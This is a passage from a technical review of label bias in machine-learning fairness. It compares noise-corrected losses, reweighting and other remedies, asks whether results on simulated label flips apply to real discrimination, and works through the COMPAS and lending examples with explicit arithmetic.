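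Wang and colleagues also adjust the fairness constraint. They estimate a group's true positive rate as (1 − ε+) times the measured true positive rate plus ε+ times the measured false positive rate. This formula is wrong for random flips. For the best classifier in the example with flipped positives, it gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60% for the disadvantaged group, although the actual rate is 80%. They derive it by assuming that once the observed label is known, the prediction gives no further information about the true class, which cannot be true if the features help predict that class.

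The same step affects their theorem that a classifier can satisfy equalized odds on noisy labels but violate it on correct ones. This can happen, but for the equalized odds classifier in the 3,000-person example, their formula gives a gap of 20 points in true positive rates and none in false positive rates, when the actual gaps are the other way round.

They tested both methods using logistic regression with an equalized odds constraint and averaged the results over five runs. Each cell in the table gives the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, followed by accuracy. The last two columns use flip rates estimated by confident learning within each group, because a developer would have to estimate them in practice.

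| Dataset | Correct labels | Noisy labels, uncorrected | Corrected loss | Group peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.5, 83.8% | 8.4, 76.1% | 1.4, 76.0% | 1.7, 75.1% |
| COMPAS arrests, two groups | 2.3, 65.2% | 3.0, 60.7% | 0.4, 62.3% | 1.1, 65.3% |
| COMPAS arrests, four groups | 5.9, 66.0% | 12.9, 53.7% | 2.5, 58.8% | 1.4, 57.6% |
| COMPAS violent offences, four groups | 0.4, 60.2% | 7.2, 52.2% | 7.8, 55.4% | 0.7, 52.7% |
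| German Credit | 0.7, 74.5% | 2.7, 70.5% | 11.1, 71.5% | 1.6, 70.5% |
| Law school | 0.6, 90.7% | 2.7, 90.2% | 2.0, 89.9% | 0.6, 90.3% |

Group peer loss reduced the gap on every dataset. The corrected loss reduced it on four and increased it on the other two, with the larger increase on German Credit. Accuracy improved clearly only on COMPAS. On German Credit with the true flip rates, group peer loss left no gap and gave an accuracy of 70%, the same as approving everyone would.

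Correcting labels that need no correction can do harm. When Wang and colleagues applied the corrected loss to Adult without adding noise, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% and the gap rose from 0.5 to 3.5 points. On the COMPAS arrest data, both methods reduced the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that those labels may contain more human bias than Adult's. The smaller gap is weak evidence of that, because the test labels would contain the same bias.

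### Reweighting the data

A developer can also give some examples more weight during training. Blum and Stangl increase the weight of the disadvantaged group's recorded positives until that group has the same weighted share of positives as the advantaged group. In the example, the disadvantaged group's 250 recorded positives need a weight of 3 to balance its 750 recorded negatives. Among the people who should be accepted, the weighted totals are then 600 positives and 300 negatives, so the algorithm accepts them. Among those who should be rejected, the totals are 150 positives and 450 negatives, so it rejects them.

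This recovers the best classifier without knowledge of the flip rate, but it relies on equal base rates. It can also fail when two biases cancel out. Suppose a disadvantaged group has 300 positives and 900 negatives, and the features separate them perfectly. One bias flips half of the positives to negative, and the other removes two-thirds of the original negatives. The data now contain 150 recorded positives among 600 people, which is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. Half of the people who should be accepted now have a negative label, so accepting all of the people who should be accepted produces as many training errors as rejecting them all. With a slightly higher flip rate, the algorithm would reject the whole group.

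*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* gives a more general justification for reweighting. Jiang and Nachum assume that you can get the true chance of each label by multiplying the observed chance by a suitable factor, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. They prove that training on suitably weighted biased examples is equivalent to training on the correct labels with a different mix of people. They add that, under mild conditions, the different mix does not affect the bias of the final classifier.

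A single weight per group cannot exactly correct for random flips. With ε+ = 0.5, a true chance of 0.8 becomes an observed chance of 0.4, and restoring it takes a weight of 6 on positive labels. A true chance of 0.2 becomes 0.1, and restoring it takes a weight of 2.25. The weight of 3 in the example restores the right decisions at a cut-off of 0.5, but not the true chances.

Reweighting can work better for selection bias. If half of a group's positives are missing from the data at random, giving the remaining positives a weight of 2 restores the true probability of a positive label for every member of the group, whatever their features.

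*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) tested existing fairness methods by adding Blum and Stangl's biases to the training data but not the test data. Many were highly vulnerable to missing people and flipped labels. Three methods kept their accuracy and fairness stable: reweighting, an adaptive version of reweighting, and exponentiated gradients, which trains under a fairness constraint.

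### Eight remedies on student records

Legast and colleagues compared eight remedies, using the original labels to measure the results. The remedies worked differently when boys' or men's scores were penalized than they did under selection bias. In one form of selection bias, "self-selection", low-scoring boys or men were more likely to be missing from the data. In another, "malicious selection", some boys or men who had passed and some girls or women who had failed were missing at random.

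Several of the remedies change a trained model's predictions. The reject option changes predictions close to the cut-off, from negative to positive for the disadvantaged group and from positive to negative for the other, until a chosen fairness measure improves. Legast and colleagues tested it with three measures: demographic parity, equal opportunity, and the average gap in true and false positive rates. Two other remedies change predictions to satisfy equalized odds or a relaxed version of it.

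| Remedy | Label bias | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Mostly helped, but could reduce accuracy when bias was strong | Worked very well |
| Massaging | Improved fairness, with mixed effects on accuracy | Often created new unfairness |
| Dropping the sensitive attribute | Worked well unless the bias affected most of the data | Worked well |
| Reject option, demographic parity | Best at moderate and high bias | Created new unfairness |
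| Reject option, equal opportunity or average gap | Improved or maintained fairness, with mixed effects otherwise | Mixed, and harmful under self-selection |
| Equalized odds adjustment | Some gains in fairness, usually at the cost of accuracy | Mixed |
| Relaxed equalized odds adjustment | No benefit or harmful | Mostly harmful |

Demographic parity was a good target under label bias because the penalty did not distort it and the groups' original pass rates were almost equal. Under selection bias, the recorded pass rates were misleading, so methods that forced predictions to match across groups produced new errors. Massaging also changed correct labels, which added label bias to data that had none.

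The direction of the changes mattered too. Self-selection removes weak male students, so the remaining men look better than men in general. Massaging and the reject option treat men as the disadvantaged group, so they can only make decisions more favourable to men, which made the distortion worse.

Unlike random flipping, the penalty relabels the boys who barely passed as failing. This weakens equal opportunity because, as in the earlier hiring example, a model that applies the same double standard can appear to have a high true positive rate for boys. That weakness may explain why the reject option usually worked better with demographic parity than with equal opportunity, even though both constraints have the same recovery condition in Blum and Stangl's model. The experiment does not directly test Blum and Stangl's theorem because Legast and colleagues left out methods that impose a constraint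 during training. They warn that such methods can lead a model to select the weaker members of a minority over better-qualified ones.

### Why dropping the sensitive attribute worked

In the original student data, gender had little relationship with the result, so removing the gender column lost almost no useful information. It also stopped the model from applying a different standard to men, unless other features revealed their gender. Legast and colleagues expect removing the column to work less well when other features reveal gender more strongly. This fits the results of Ceccon and colleagues, who found large gaps even without using the sensitive attribute as an input.

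Leaving out gender worked least well on the science course, where 82% of the students were men. Without gender, a model learns a single standard from everyone's labels, and most of the labels on this course came from men, the penalized group. If labels are flipped at random, the features reveal nothing about gender, and ε+ is 0.5 for men, the true probability needed for a positive prediction rises from 0.5 to about 0.85 on the science course, but only to about 0.53 on the social science course, where 12% of the students were men. Both groups on the science course would face the same standard, but it would be far too strict.

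### Stating the bias mechanism

Developers may not notice that all of these remedies contain assumptions about how the bias arose. With ProbLog4Fairness, a method by Adriaensen and colleagues, developers must write these assumptions down in ProbLog, a programming language for rules that apply with a stated probability.

A program for biased lending might contain two rules. An applicant from a poor neighbourhood encounters bias with probability 0.21, and an applicant gets a loan if they can repay it and do not encounter bias. A neural network estimates the probability that the applicant can repay. The rules convert this estimate into a predicted probability of the recorded decision, and training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the records. Once trained, the network can make decisions without the rules.

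A full program for label bias needs ε+ and ε− for each group. The developer can also write rules for biased features or for several biases at once.

This approach does not need equal base rates. Adriaensen and colleagues created synthetic data in which the groups' true rates differed, added label bias and gave the program the correct flip rates. The trained model came close to reproducing the true difference between the groups. Dropping the sensitive attribute, massaging and a method that adjusts finished predictions all pushed the difference towards zero, so they removed the legitimate part along with the bias.

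The result depends on the noise rates the developer enters. In another experiment, the true bias probability was 0.3, and the researchers varied the value entered for it. Accuracy was highest at the correct value, and small errors made little difference. The arithmetic for one-sided flips is consistent with this. If ε+ is 0.3 and the developer enters 0.25, the true chance needed for acceptance is about 0.54 instead of 0.5. Entering 0.5 would lower it to about 0.36, which is too lenient a standard for the group.

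The noise rates have to come from background knowledge or from a small set of cases with both true and biased labels, because the biased data alone fit more than one set of rates. If 20% of a group is labeled positive, it could be that 40% is truly positive and half of those cases are labeled negative, or that 20% is truly positive and every label is right.

Adriaensen and colleagues also tested their program on the student records that include both other people's predictions and the actual exam results. It had a higher F1 score on the actual results than dropping the attribute, massaging or adjusting the predictions, although those methods did better on the biased labels. A simpler program, which assumed that nobody who failed had been labelled as passing, did better than the full one. They suggest that the rates the full program used for this kind of mislabelling may have been inaccurate,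 because only 67 girls and 82 boys had actually failed.

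## Whether results on simulated noise carry over to real discrimination

Adriaensen and colleagues could enter the correct flip rates because they had set those rates themselves. A bank or a court cannot do that. If it expects a real model or remedy to behave as one did in a simulation, it relies on five premises:

1. A correct label exists for each person, and the dataset holds it.
2. Label errors depend only on a person's group and true class.
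3. Discrimination changes labels but leaves people's features, and the choice of who is in the data, as they were.
4. The flip rates in the experiment are close to the real ones.
5. Discrimination consists of wrong labels.

Some claims do not depend on all five premises. One possible case in which a fairness constraint does harm is enough to prove that it can. In a stress test, which checks how a method performs under a specified fault, the fault must be possible but need not be typical. A forecast of how many qualified women a particular hiring model will reject requires all five premises to hold at least roughly.

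### A correct label exists, and the dataset holds it

Some labels record a fact, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan, but others stand in for something nobody can look up. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that wants to hire good employees and trains a model on past performance reviews. The company relies on reviews because it cannot directly measure the quality of an employee, which has many sides and depends partly on what a society values. Research has repeatedly found such reviews to be skewed against some groups. If an experimenter turns a fifth of women's good reviews into bad ones, a perfect repair method would only restore the reviewers' original opinions, including any bias already in them.

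Even when there is a true outcome, the dataset may record something else. Fawkes and colleagues examined 14 fairness benchmarks, each tied to a concrete decision, and judged that 69% of them use a proxy for the outcome that matters.

The choice of reference labels can change whether a model is judged fair. *False Confidence* (2026) scored one model's outlines of neck vertebrae on 76 medical images against both experts' outlines and outlines drawn by another model. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.897 with the experts' labels and 0.973 with the automatic ones. Changing the labels also reversed the conclusion about whether there was a statistically significant fairness problem. The two models had learned partly from the same expert labels, so they shared errors that the automatic labels could not reveal.

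Legast and colleagues argue in their defence that an experiment needs only a fixed starting point. This works for questions about learning algorithms, but it is weaker for questions about how much harm label errors do, because suspect benchmark labels can make added errors look more or less harmful than they are. The datasets with two sets of labels are too few and too small to settle the matter in general.

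Blum and Stangl's theorem holds even if real data have no correct labels, because its conclusion is conditional on such labels existing. The finding that a repair method failed to recover the labels an experimenter had changed also holds. But a claim that the repaired model now judges real applicants correctly does not hold without correct labels.

### Errors depend only on group and class

Under group-dependent noise, every qualified woman is equally likely to be wrongly rejected. Real prejudice may well be more selective, as when the recruiters in the earlier example rejected only the lowest-scoring qualified women. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, call a constant noise rate unrealistic for arrest records, because unequal policing affects some offences, such as drug crimes, more than others.

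The effect of label errors depends heavily on which people they hit. In the invented group, people's true chances of being positive are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Turning a fifth of the group's positive labels negative lowers its recorded base rate from 50% to 40%, whichever fifth is changed. The table shows the effect on a model that learns the recorded chances exactly and accepts people whose recorded chance is above 0.5.

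| Positives that lose their label | True chance needed for acceptance | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All those with a true chance below 0.45 | 0.50 | 75% |
| A random fifth | 0.625 | 61% |
| All those with a true chance between 0.50 and 0.67 | 0.67 | 55% |
| Just enough of those between 0.50 and 0.95 to lower each person's recorded chance to 0.5 | 0.95 | 10% |

In the first row the errors do no harm, because the model rejects those people anyway. The last row is a worst case that no recruiter would match exactly. But all four rows have the same average flip rate, number of wrong labels and recorded base rate, so an experimenter couldn't distinguish them using the statistics usually reported.

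*Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) is the largest recent test of different kinds of label noise, covering 15 tabular datasets and 22 types of model. It criticises earlier work on group-dependent noise for using only random flips within groups. It defines six kinds of noise, but its main experiments use two. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. "Biased noise" flips labels in one subgroup of each dataset, such as poor people in data on high blood pressure, at a rate of 30% and mostly in one direction.

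The models stayed fairly accurate under random noise. The average accuracy of Robust-GBDT, a method based on decision trees, fell only from 85.4% on clean data to 84.3% at noise rates of 30% and 40%. The accuracy of a support vector machine, a simpler model, fell from 83.4% to 78.1%. For the stronger models, Jackson and colleagues found a statistically significant loss only at 50% noise.

Biased noise did more damage than random noise, with fewer errors. Jackson and colleagues put the overall share of affected labels at about 7%, yet the equal opportunity gap grew by 0.216 on average. This was often not visible in accuracy. In the unemployment data, accuracy stayed at about 97% while the equal opportunity gap of logistic regression rose from about 0.16 to as much as 0.79. Tree-based boosting methods were steadier under random noise, but under biased noise a well-tuned transformer, a kind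 of neural network, ranked people better than the best boosting method on 10 of 13 datasets.

These results agree with the earlier arithmetic, in which flipping labels in one direction moves a group's cut-off, but flipping them in both directions at the same rate, below one half, leaves a cut-off of 0.5 in place. *Fault Lines* is therefore good evidence that the arithmetic holds for many datasets and modern models. However, its main experiments, like the earlier work, flip labels at random within the subgroup, so they don't test errors that cluster on borderline cases. The 7% may also be too high. It equals 30% of the subgroup's share of the data, but in the blood pressure example the noise affects only people with a positive label, so fewer labels would change.

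Jackson and colleagues' additional experiments depart further from the premise. In hospital data, they made the flip rate rise steadily with age. Patients aged 30 to 40 had fewer wrong labels than older patients but a larger equalized odds gap. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to inflated labels among the older patients, which distorted the model's false positive rates. An analyst who assumed that harm falls on the group with the most label errors would have picked the wrong group.

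*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) does place label errors near the decision boundary, where classification is most uncertain. It uses a series of synthetic clinical datasets, each with a different fault, and pairs the one with these errors with a version of massaging. This shows that such bias is easy to simulate, but it is no evidence that real bias takes this form. Each dataset contains the fault that one of the remedies is meant to correct, so the test favoured the remedies.

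In Souligne and colleagues' experiments, applying a single remedy reduced the equalized odds gap by 0.0175 on average across all the synthetic datasets. They then tried the remedies on the records of 11,160 patients with an irregular heartbeat, to predict who would have a stroke within two years. Only 22.3% of the runs with a single remedy reduced the gap, and on average it grew by 0.072. Combining several remedies increased it by 0.163 on average.

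This is a striking failure to carry over, though label noise may not be the reason. In the training states, 9% of patients were Black and 7% had a stroke, compared with 28% and 15% in the test states. The groups were also small. If strokes were equally common in every group, the test data would contain only about 50 strokes each among Black men and Black women, so each stroke would change a group's true positive rate by 2 percentage points. Souligne and colleagues also did not know which faults, if any, the real records contained.

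One point in favour of assuming that flip rates depend only on group and class is that data can sometimes refute the assumption. Favier and colleagues derive conditions that biased data must meet if it holds. In one of their toy datasets, the recorded chance of a positive label is 1/3 for both men and women with a bachelor's degree, and 2/3 for both with a doctorate. With a master's degree, it is 2/3 for men but 1/3 for women. If a person's true chance depends on the degree and not on sex, flip rates that depend only on sex and class would make the women's recorded chances a straight-line function of the men's. No straight line fits these numbers, so the errors must also depend on the degree.

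The test requires very accurate knowledge of the recorded chances, which Favier and colleagues acknowledge is a significant challenge with real data. It also depends on the assumption about true chances. A dataset that passes may still contain errors of another kind.

If errors depend on features, constraints and corrections that assume random flips lose their guarantees, including the guarantee of recovering the best classifier under equal opportunity. The counterexamples still hold, including those in which a fairness constraint ruins a good model, and so does the general warning that a few errors concentrated in one group can do more harm than many spread over everyone. The exact losses at a given flip rate do not carry over, nor does a ranking of remedies by how well they undo random flips.

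### Discrimination leaves the features and the sample untouched

Flipping a person's label leaves the rest of their record unchanged and removes nobody from the dataset. Unequal schooling also changes other parts of the record. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) models a university that wants to admit students by their potential, which is assumed to be equally distributed across groups. In this model, a student's group affects both the school grades that the university uses to select students and the university grades that later serve as the label. Correcting every label would still leave the school grades distorted.

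An example shows why this matters for the choice of remedy. Suppose students succeed at university if their ability is 60 or more, and fail otherwise. Grades equal ability at the advantaged group's schools, but fall 10 points below it at the disadvantaged group's schools, which are short of teachers. All the labels are correct. A model that can recognise the group learns to accept advantaged students with grades of 60 or more and disadvantaged students with grades of 50 or more, and makes no mistakes. If the model cannot recognise the group, it must treat everyone with a grade of 55 the same, although those from the disadvantaged group would succeed and the others would fail.

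When labels are flipped, recognising the group lets a model hold its members to a stricter standard, but in this example it lets the model correct for their schools. Dropping the sensitive attribute would therefore create unfairness here, although it worked well in most of Legast and colleagues' experiments with penalised labels.

The other condition fails for loans that a bank never granted because, as Fawkes and colleagues point out, the bank knows who repaid only among the people it approved. The table compares two invented groups of applicants with the same ability to repay, where the bank holds the disadvantaged group to a higher standard.

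| | Disadvantaged group | Advantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 700 | 700 |
| Approved | 400 | 800 |
| Approved and repaid | 360 | 640 |
| Repayment rate in the bank's records | 90% | 80% |
| Share of positive labels if refused applicants stay in the data as negatives | 36% | 64% |

Simulating this bank's discrimination by flipping labels would produce the last row, and a model trained on that data would be too harsh on the disadvantaged group. The bank's actual records would push a model in the opposite direction, because they make that group look like the safer one. The same can happen with data from police searches.

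Discrimination can distort the data before anyone applies. If women know that a firm rarely hires them, few will apply, and Fawkes and colleagues note that such a firm can look fair when an auditor compares its hires with its applicants. The auditor has to decide which people the measure should cover before measuring anything. Fawkes and colleagues found selection bias in 85% of the benchmarks they examined.

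Remedies that work for label noise can fail under selection bias. Favier and colleagues prove that if selection bias harms only one of two groups, even the model that is fair in the whole population will usually show a demographic parity gap on the biased data. In their experiments on artificial data, adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that its predictions do not reveal the group, reduced disparity well under label bias but not under selection bias. Reweighting should in theory reverse selection bias, but it also did worse than expected there. They have no firm explanation, but suspect that random forests, the type of model they used, respond less to weights.

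One way to meet the objection is to simulate the discriminatory process instead of its effect on labels. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) does this with an agent-based model, a program in which simulated individuals act according to rules. The model represents a loan application process with several systemic biases affecting two demographic groups, and it produces datasets for training classifiers. This kind of simulation can leave refused applicants out of the data, which flipping labels cannot do. But its programmers have to write rules for every step and need evidence for each one.

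Rateike and colleagues instead change how decisions are made, giving every applicant some chance of acceptance so that over time the university also sees how students it would normally reject perform. Their method gives more weight to the results of students who had a small chance of admission, because each represents many who were rejected. It also learns from the features of rejected applicants, whose labels are missing. In their tests, its decisions were fairer, more useful to the institution and more stable over time than those of an earlier method that ignored rejected applicants. An experiment that starts with a label for everyone cannot test this kind of remedy.

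Results on flipped labels still apply where it is plausible that prejudice affects only the labels, as when several doctors classify the same scans or several teachers mark the same essays. The results are a poor guide to lending, admissions and policing, where past decisions determined who has a label at all.

### The chosen rate is realistic

Experimenters often choose a noise rate because it produces a visible effect. Jackson and colleagues chose 30% to get a strong enough signal without overwhelming the data. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a comparison of fairness methods, used the generator by Baumann and colleagues and tried different settings until the fairness measures indicated strong bias. Ceccon and colleagues flipped every positive label in the disadvantaged group. These settings are reasonable for a stress test, but a result at 30% does not show what happens in a company where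 the rate is 3%.

Estimating the real noise rate from biased data is difficult. Fogliato and colleagues applied two standard methods to COMPAS, both of which assume constant noise within each race. One assumes that some people are certain to reoffend. Under that assumption, if the highest predicted chance of rearrest is 0.85, the remaining 0.15 is the rate at which reoffenders escape arrest. The other makes the stronger assumption that the features fully determine who reoffends. Across four types of model, the first method gave rates of 12% to 18% for white defendants, and the second gave 54% to 55%. Fogliato and colleagues do not trust these estimates, because the assumptions probably don't hold and the models predict rearrest poorly.

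Newer audits have similar trouble. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) looked for group-linked errors in image labels by checking where a model's predictions differed from them. The audit could detect which group had more errors and their direction, but it became less sensitive when the model had also learned the errors. The paper advises treating the results as signs of possible bias rather than estimates of the error rate.

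Fogliato and colleagues therefore ask instead how much label bias it would take to overturn a conclusion. They apply this to the dispute over whether COMPAS treats Black and white defendants equally. They suppose that some white defendants, whom they call hidden recidivists, reoffended without being caught. They also assume that nobody was arrested for an offence they did not commit, and that the records for Black defendants are correct. The share of white defendants who are hidden recidivists is α, which can also be read as the extra share of hidden recidivists among white defendants compared with Black defendants.

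Let p01 be the share of white defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk and who have no recorded new offence, and p00 the share rated low risk with no recorded new offence. Then the true false positive rate lies between these limits:

(p01 − α) / (p00 + p01 − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ p01 / (p00 + p01 − α)

Let p10 be the share rated low risk who have a recorded new offence, and p11 the share rated high risk who have one. The false negative rate, the share of reoffenders rated low risk, has the limits

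p10 / (p10 + p11 + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (p10 + α) / (p10 + p11 + α)

About 39% of white defendants in the data have a recorded new offence, and Fogliato and colleagues report a false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 48% for this group. Out of 1,000 white defendants, then, 390 have a recorded new offence, and 187 of these were rated low risk. Of the other 610, 140 were rated high risk. If α is 0.12, white defendants' true reoffending rate is about the same as the recorded rate for Black defendants. In that case, 120 of the 610 are hidden recidivists, and the flip rate ε+ is about 0.24.

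The number of true non-reoffenders drops to 490. If all 120 hidden recidivists had been rated high risk, only 20 of the 140 high-risk ratings would be mistakes, giving a false positive rate of 4% and a false negative rate of 37%. If all 120 had been rated low risk, all 140 high-risk ratings would be mistakes, and the rates would be 29% and 60%.

In the records, white defendants have a lower false positive rate and a higher false negative rate than Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues show that correcting the labels would widen at least one of these gaps, wherever in this range the truth lies. Correction would narrow the first gap only if COMPAS rated at most 23% of hidden recidivists high risk, and the second only if it rated at least 52% of them high risk, and both cannot be true. Fogliato and colleagues also show that the gaps could be even larger if the true reoffending rates were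 the same, although some commentators had explained the gaps as a side effect of unequal reoffending rates.

They also tested calibration, which requires that people with the same risk score reoffend at the same rate regardless of race. COMPAS passes this test on recorded arrests. It could fail with α at 0.04, depending on who the hidden recidivists are, and might fail with α at 0.07 whoever they are. In a second test that compares the races at each of the ten score levels, 20 hidden recidivists, all at level 8, were enough to reverse the result.

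A tool that Fogliato and colleagues built from Pennsylvania sentencing data showed the opposite pattern. It failed the test because it overestimated the risk of rearrest for white offenders. Of 31,607 white offenders, 13,552 had a recorded new offence. Counting 1,001 suitably chosen others as hidden reoffenders made the tool pass, so the apparent unfairness could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest.

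These are worst cases. COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants, and with α at 0.12 the true value could be between 0.51 and 0.84. Fogliato and colleagues expect hidden recidivists to be spread across the scores, which would make the limits overly cautious. The assumption about race can also be backwards. In the data on violent incidents described earlier, police generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for assault and robbery, so more of the hidden offenders might be Black.

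Fawkes and colleagues built a general version of this analysis that handles proxy labels, selection and several other faults at once. They applied it to three types of classifier on the 14 benchmarks. Even small departures from perfect data often made the possible range of a fairness measure too wide to be useful. Demographic parity was the most robust measure. Measures based on predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be right equally often in each group, were the most fragile.

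A change in a few labels can also alter the decision about one person. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, offer a way to check this:

1. Choose the person, and mark the training labels that might be biased, for example those of similar people in the same group with the same outcome.
2. Set a limit on how many labels may change.
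3. Rank the marked labels by their likely influence on the person's prediction. Half of the ranking comes from a linear regression, for which the influence of each label has an exact formula. The other half measures how similarly the neural network's units respond to the training example and to the person.
4. Flip the label at the top of the list, retrain the network and see whether the prediction changes. If it does not, flip the top two, and continue up to the limit.

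The ranking is necessary because there are far too many combinations to try. With 10,000 training examples, there are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 labels.

Kim and colleagues tested more than 1,100 people from seven fairness datasets. On the three smallest, they allowed only one training label to be flipped and could check every possible flip. Flipping one label could change the prediction for 65 of 313 people, and the method found 61 of those cases. On COMPAS, Adult and two banking datasets, they allowed flips in up to 0.1% of the training labels and tested 200 people from each. The method changed the predictions for between 9% and 22% of them. Flipping randomly chosen labels, with the same number of attempts, changed between 2.5% and 7.5%.

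Changing a fifth of women's positive labels to negative in Adult alters about 0.7% of the dataset's labels, seven times the limit in this audit. Very low rates of label error can therefore matter to individuals if the errors fall on influential examples. The audit shows that a decision depends on a few labels, but not that those labels are wrong. Kim and colleagues leave it to social scientists to say how many labels are likely to be biased in a real case.

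Analysts can still make sound conditional claims when nobody knows the real rate of label noise. For example, they can say that COMPAS might no longer be calibrated if 4% of white defendants had reoffended unnoticed, and others can argue about whether that is likely. An experiment that covers many rates can show where a method begins to fail, but a result at one chosen rate can't show how much harm biased labels are doing in a particular court or company.

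### Discrimination consists of wrong labels

A label can be accurate and still record an injustice, as the income labels in Adult would if employers underpaid women. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a bank that approves loans with one model and sets interest rates with another. If the second model charges one group more, its members will find it harder to repay and more of them will default. Because these defaults really happened, a classifier trained on them will correctly predict that the group is riskier, and the bank can cite them to justify refusing more of the group's applications.

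Two people each borrow $10,000 for five years and can spare $220 a month. The first is charged 8% a year, owes about $203 a month, and repays the loan. The second is charged 14%, owes about $233 a month, and defaults. If the bank chose the higher rate because of the second borrower's race, it caused the default, but its records label both outcomes correctly. Fawkes and colleagues judge that in 85% of the benchmarks they examined, an institution's other policies could affect the outcome it predicts in this way.

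A defender of label noise can redefine the correct label as the outcome the person would have had under fair treatment. The second borrower's correct label would then be "repaid", and the recorded default would be an error. The mathematics of flip rates applies again, but nobody can observe what would have happened at 8%, so the dataset no longer contains the correct label. The errors also depend on more than group and class, because the higher interest rate causes defaults only among borrowers who can afford $203 a month but not $233.

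Training a model on the corrected label could even do harm. The model would approve the second borrower, who would default if the bank still charged 14%, consistent with the original records. The remedy is to lower the interest rate, which no change to the labels, the loss or the cut-off can do.

Favier and colleagues defend the simplification with what they call a "banality of evil" principle. They assume that bias depends primarily on the sensitive attribute, because the mathematical analysis requires it. They do not present this as a theory of discrimination, and they write that the causes of bias are extremely complex and rooted in sociology, philosophy and history, so computer science alone cannot solve the problem. They believe their results are still informative in more general cases, but accept that the results may not model the real world perfectly.

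This is a fair defence of their main conclusion, that a remedy suited to one type of bias can fail under another. They need only clear cases of each type to show this, and a simplified world provides them. The same argument is a weaker defence of using label noise as a general model of discrimination. In a fair world, the overcharged borrower would have a lower interest rate and a different outcome, but their definition of label bias changes only the label.

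When the injustice lies in the outcome itself, experiments with flipped labels can still show how errors in the rest of the records affect a model. But the bank cannot use them to work out how many defaults its interest rates caused, which would require evidence of how often similar borrowers default at lower rates, for instance from a trial that varies the rate at random.
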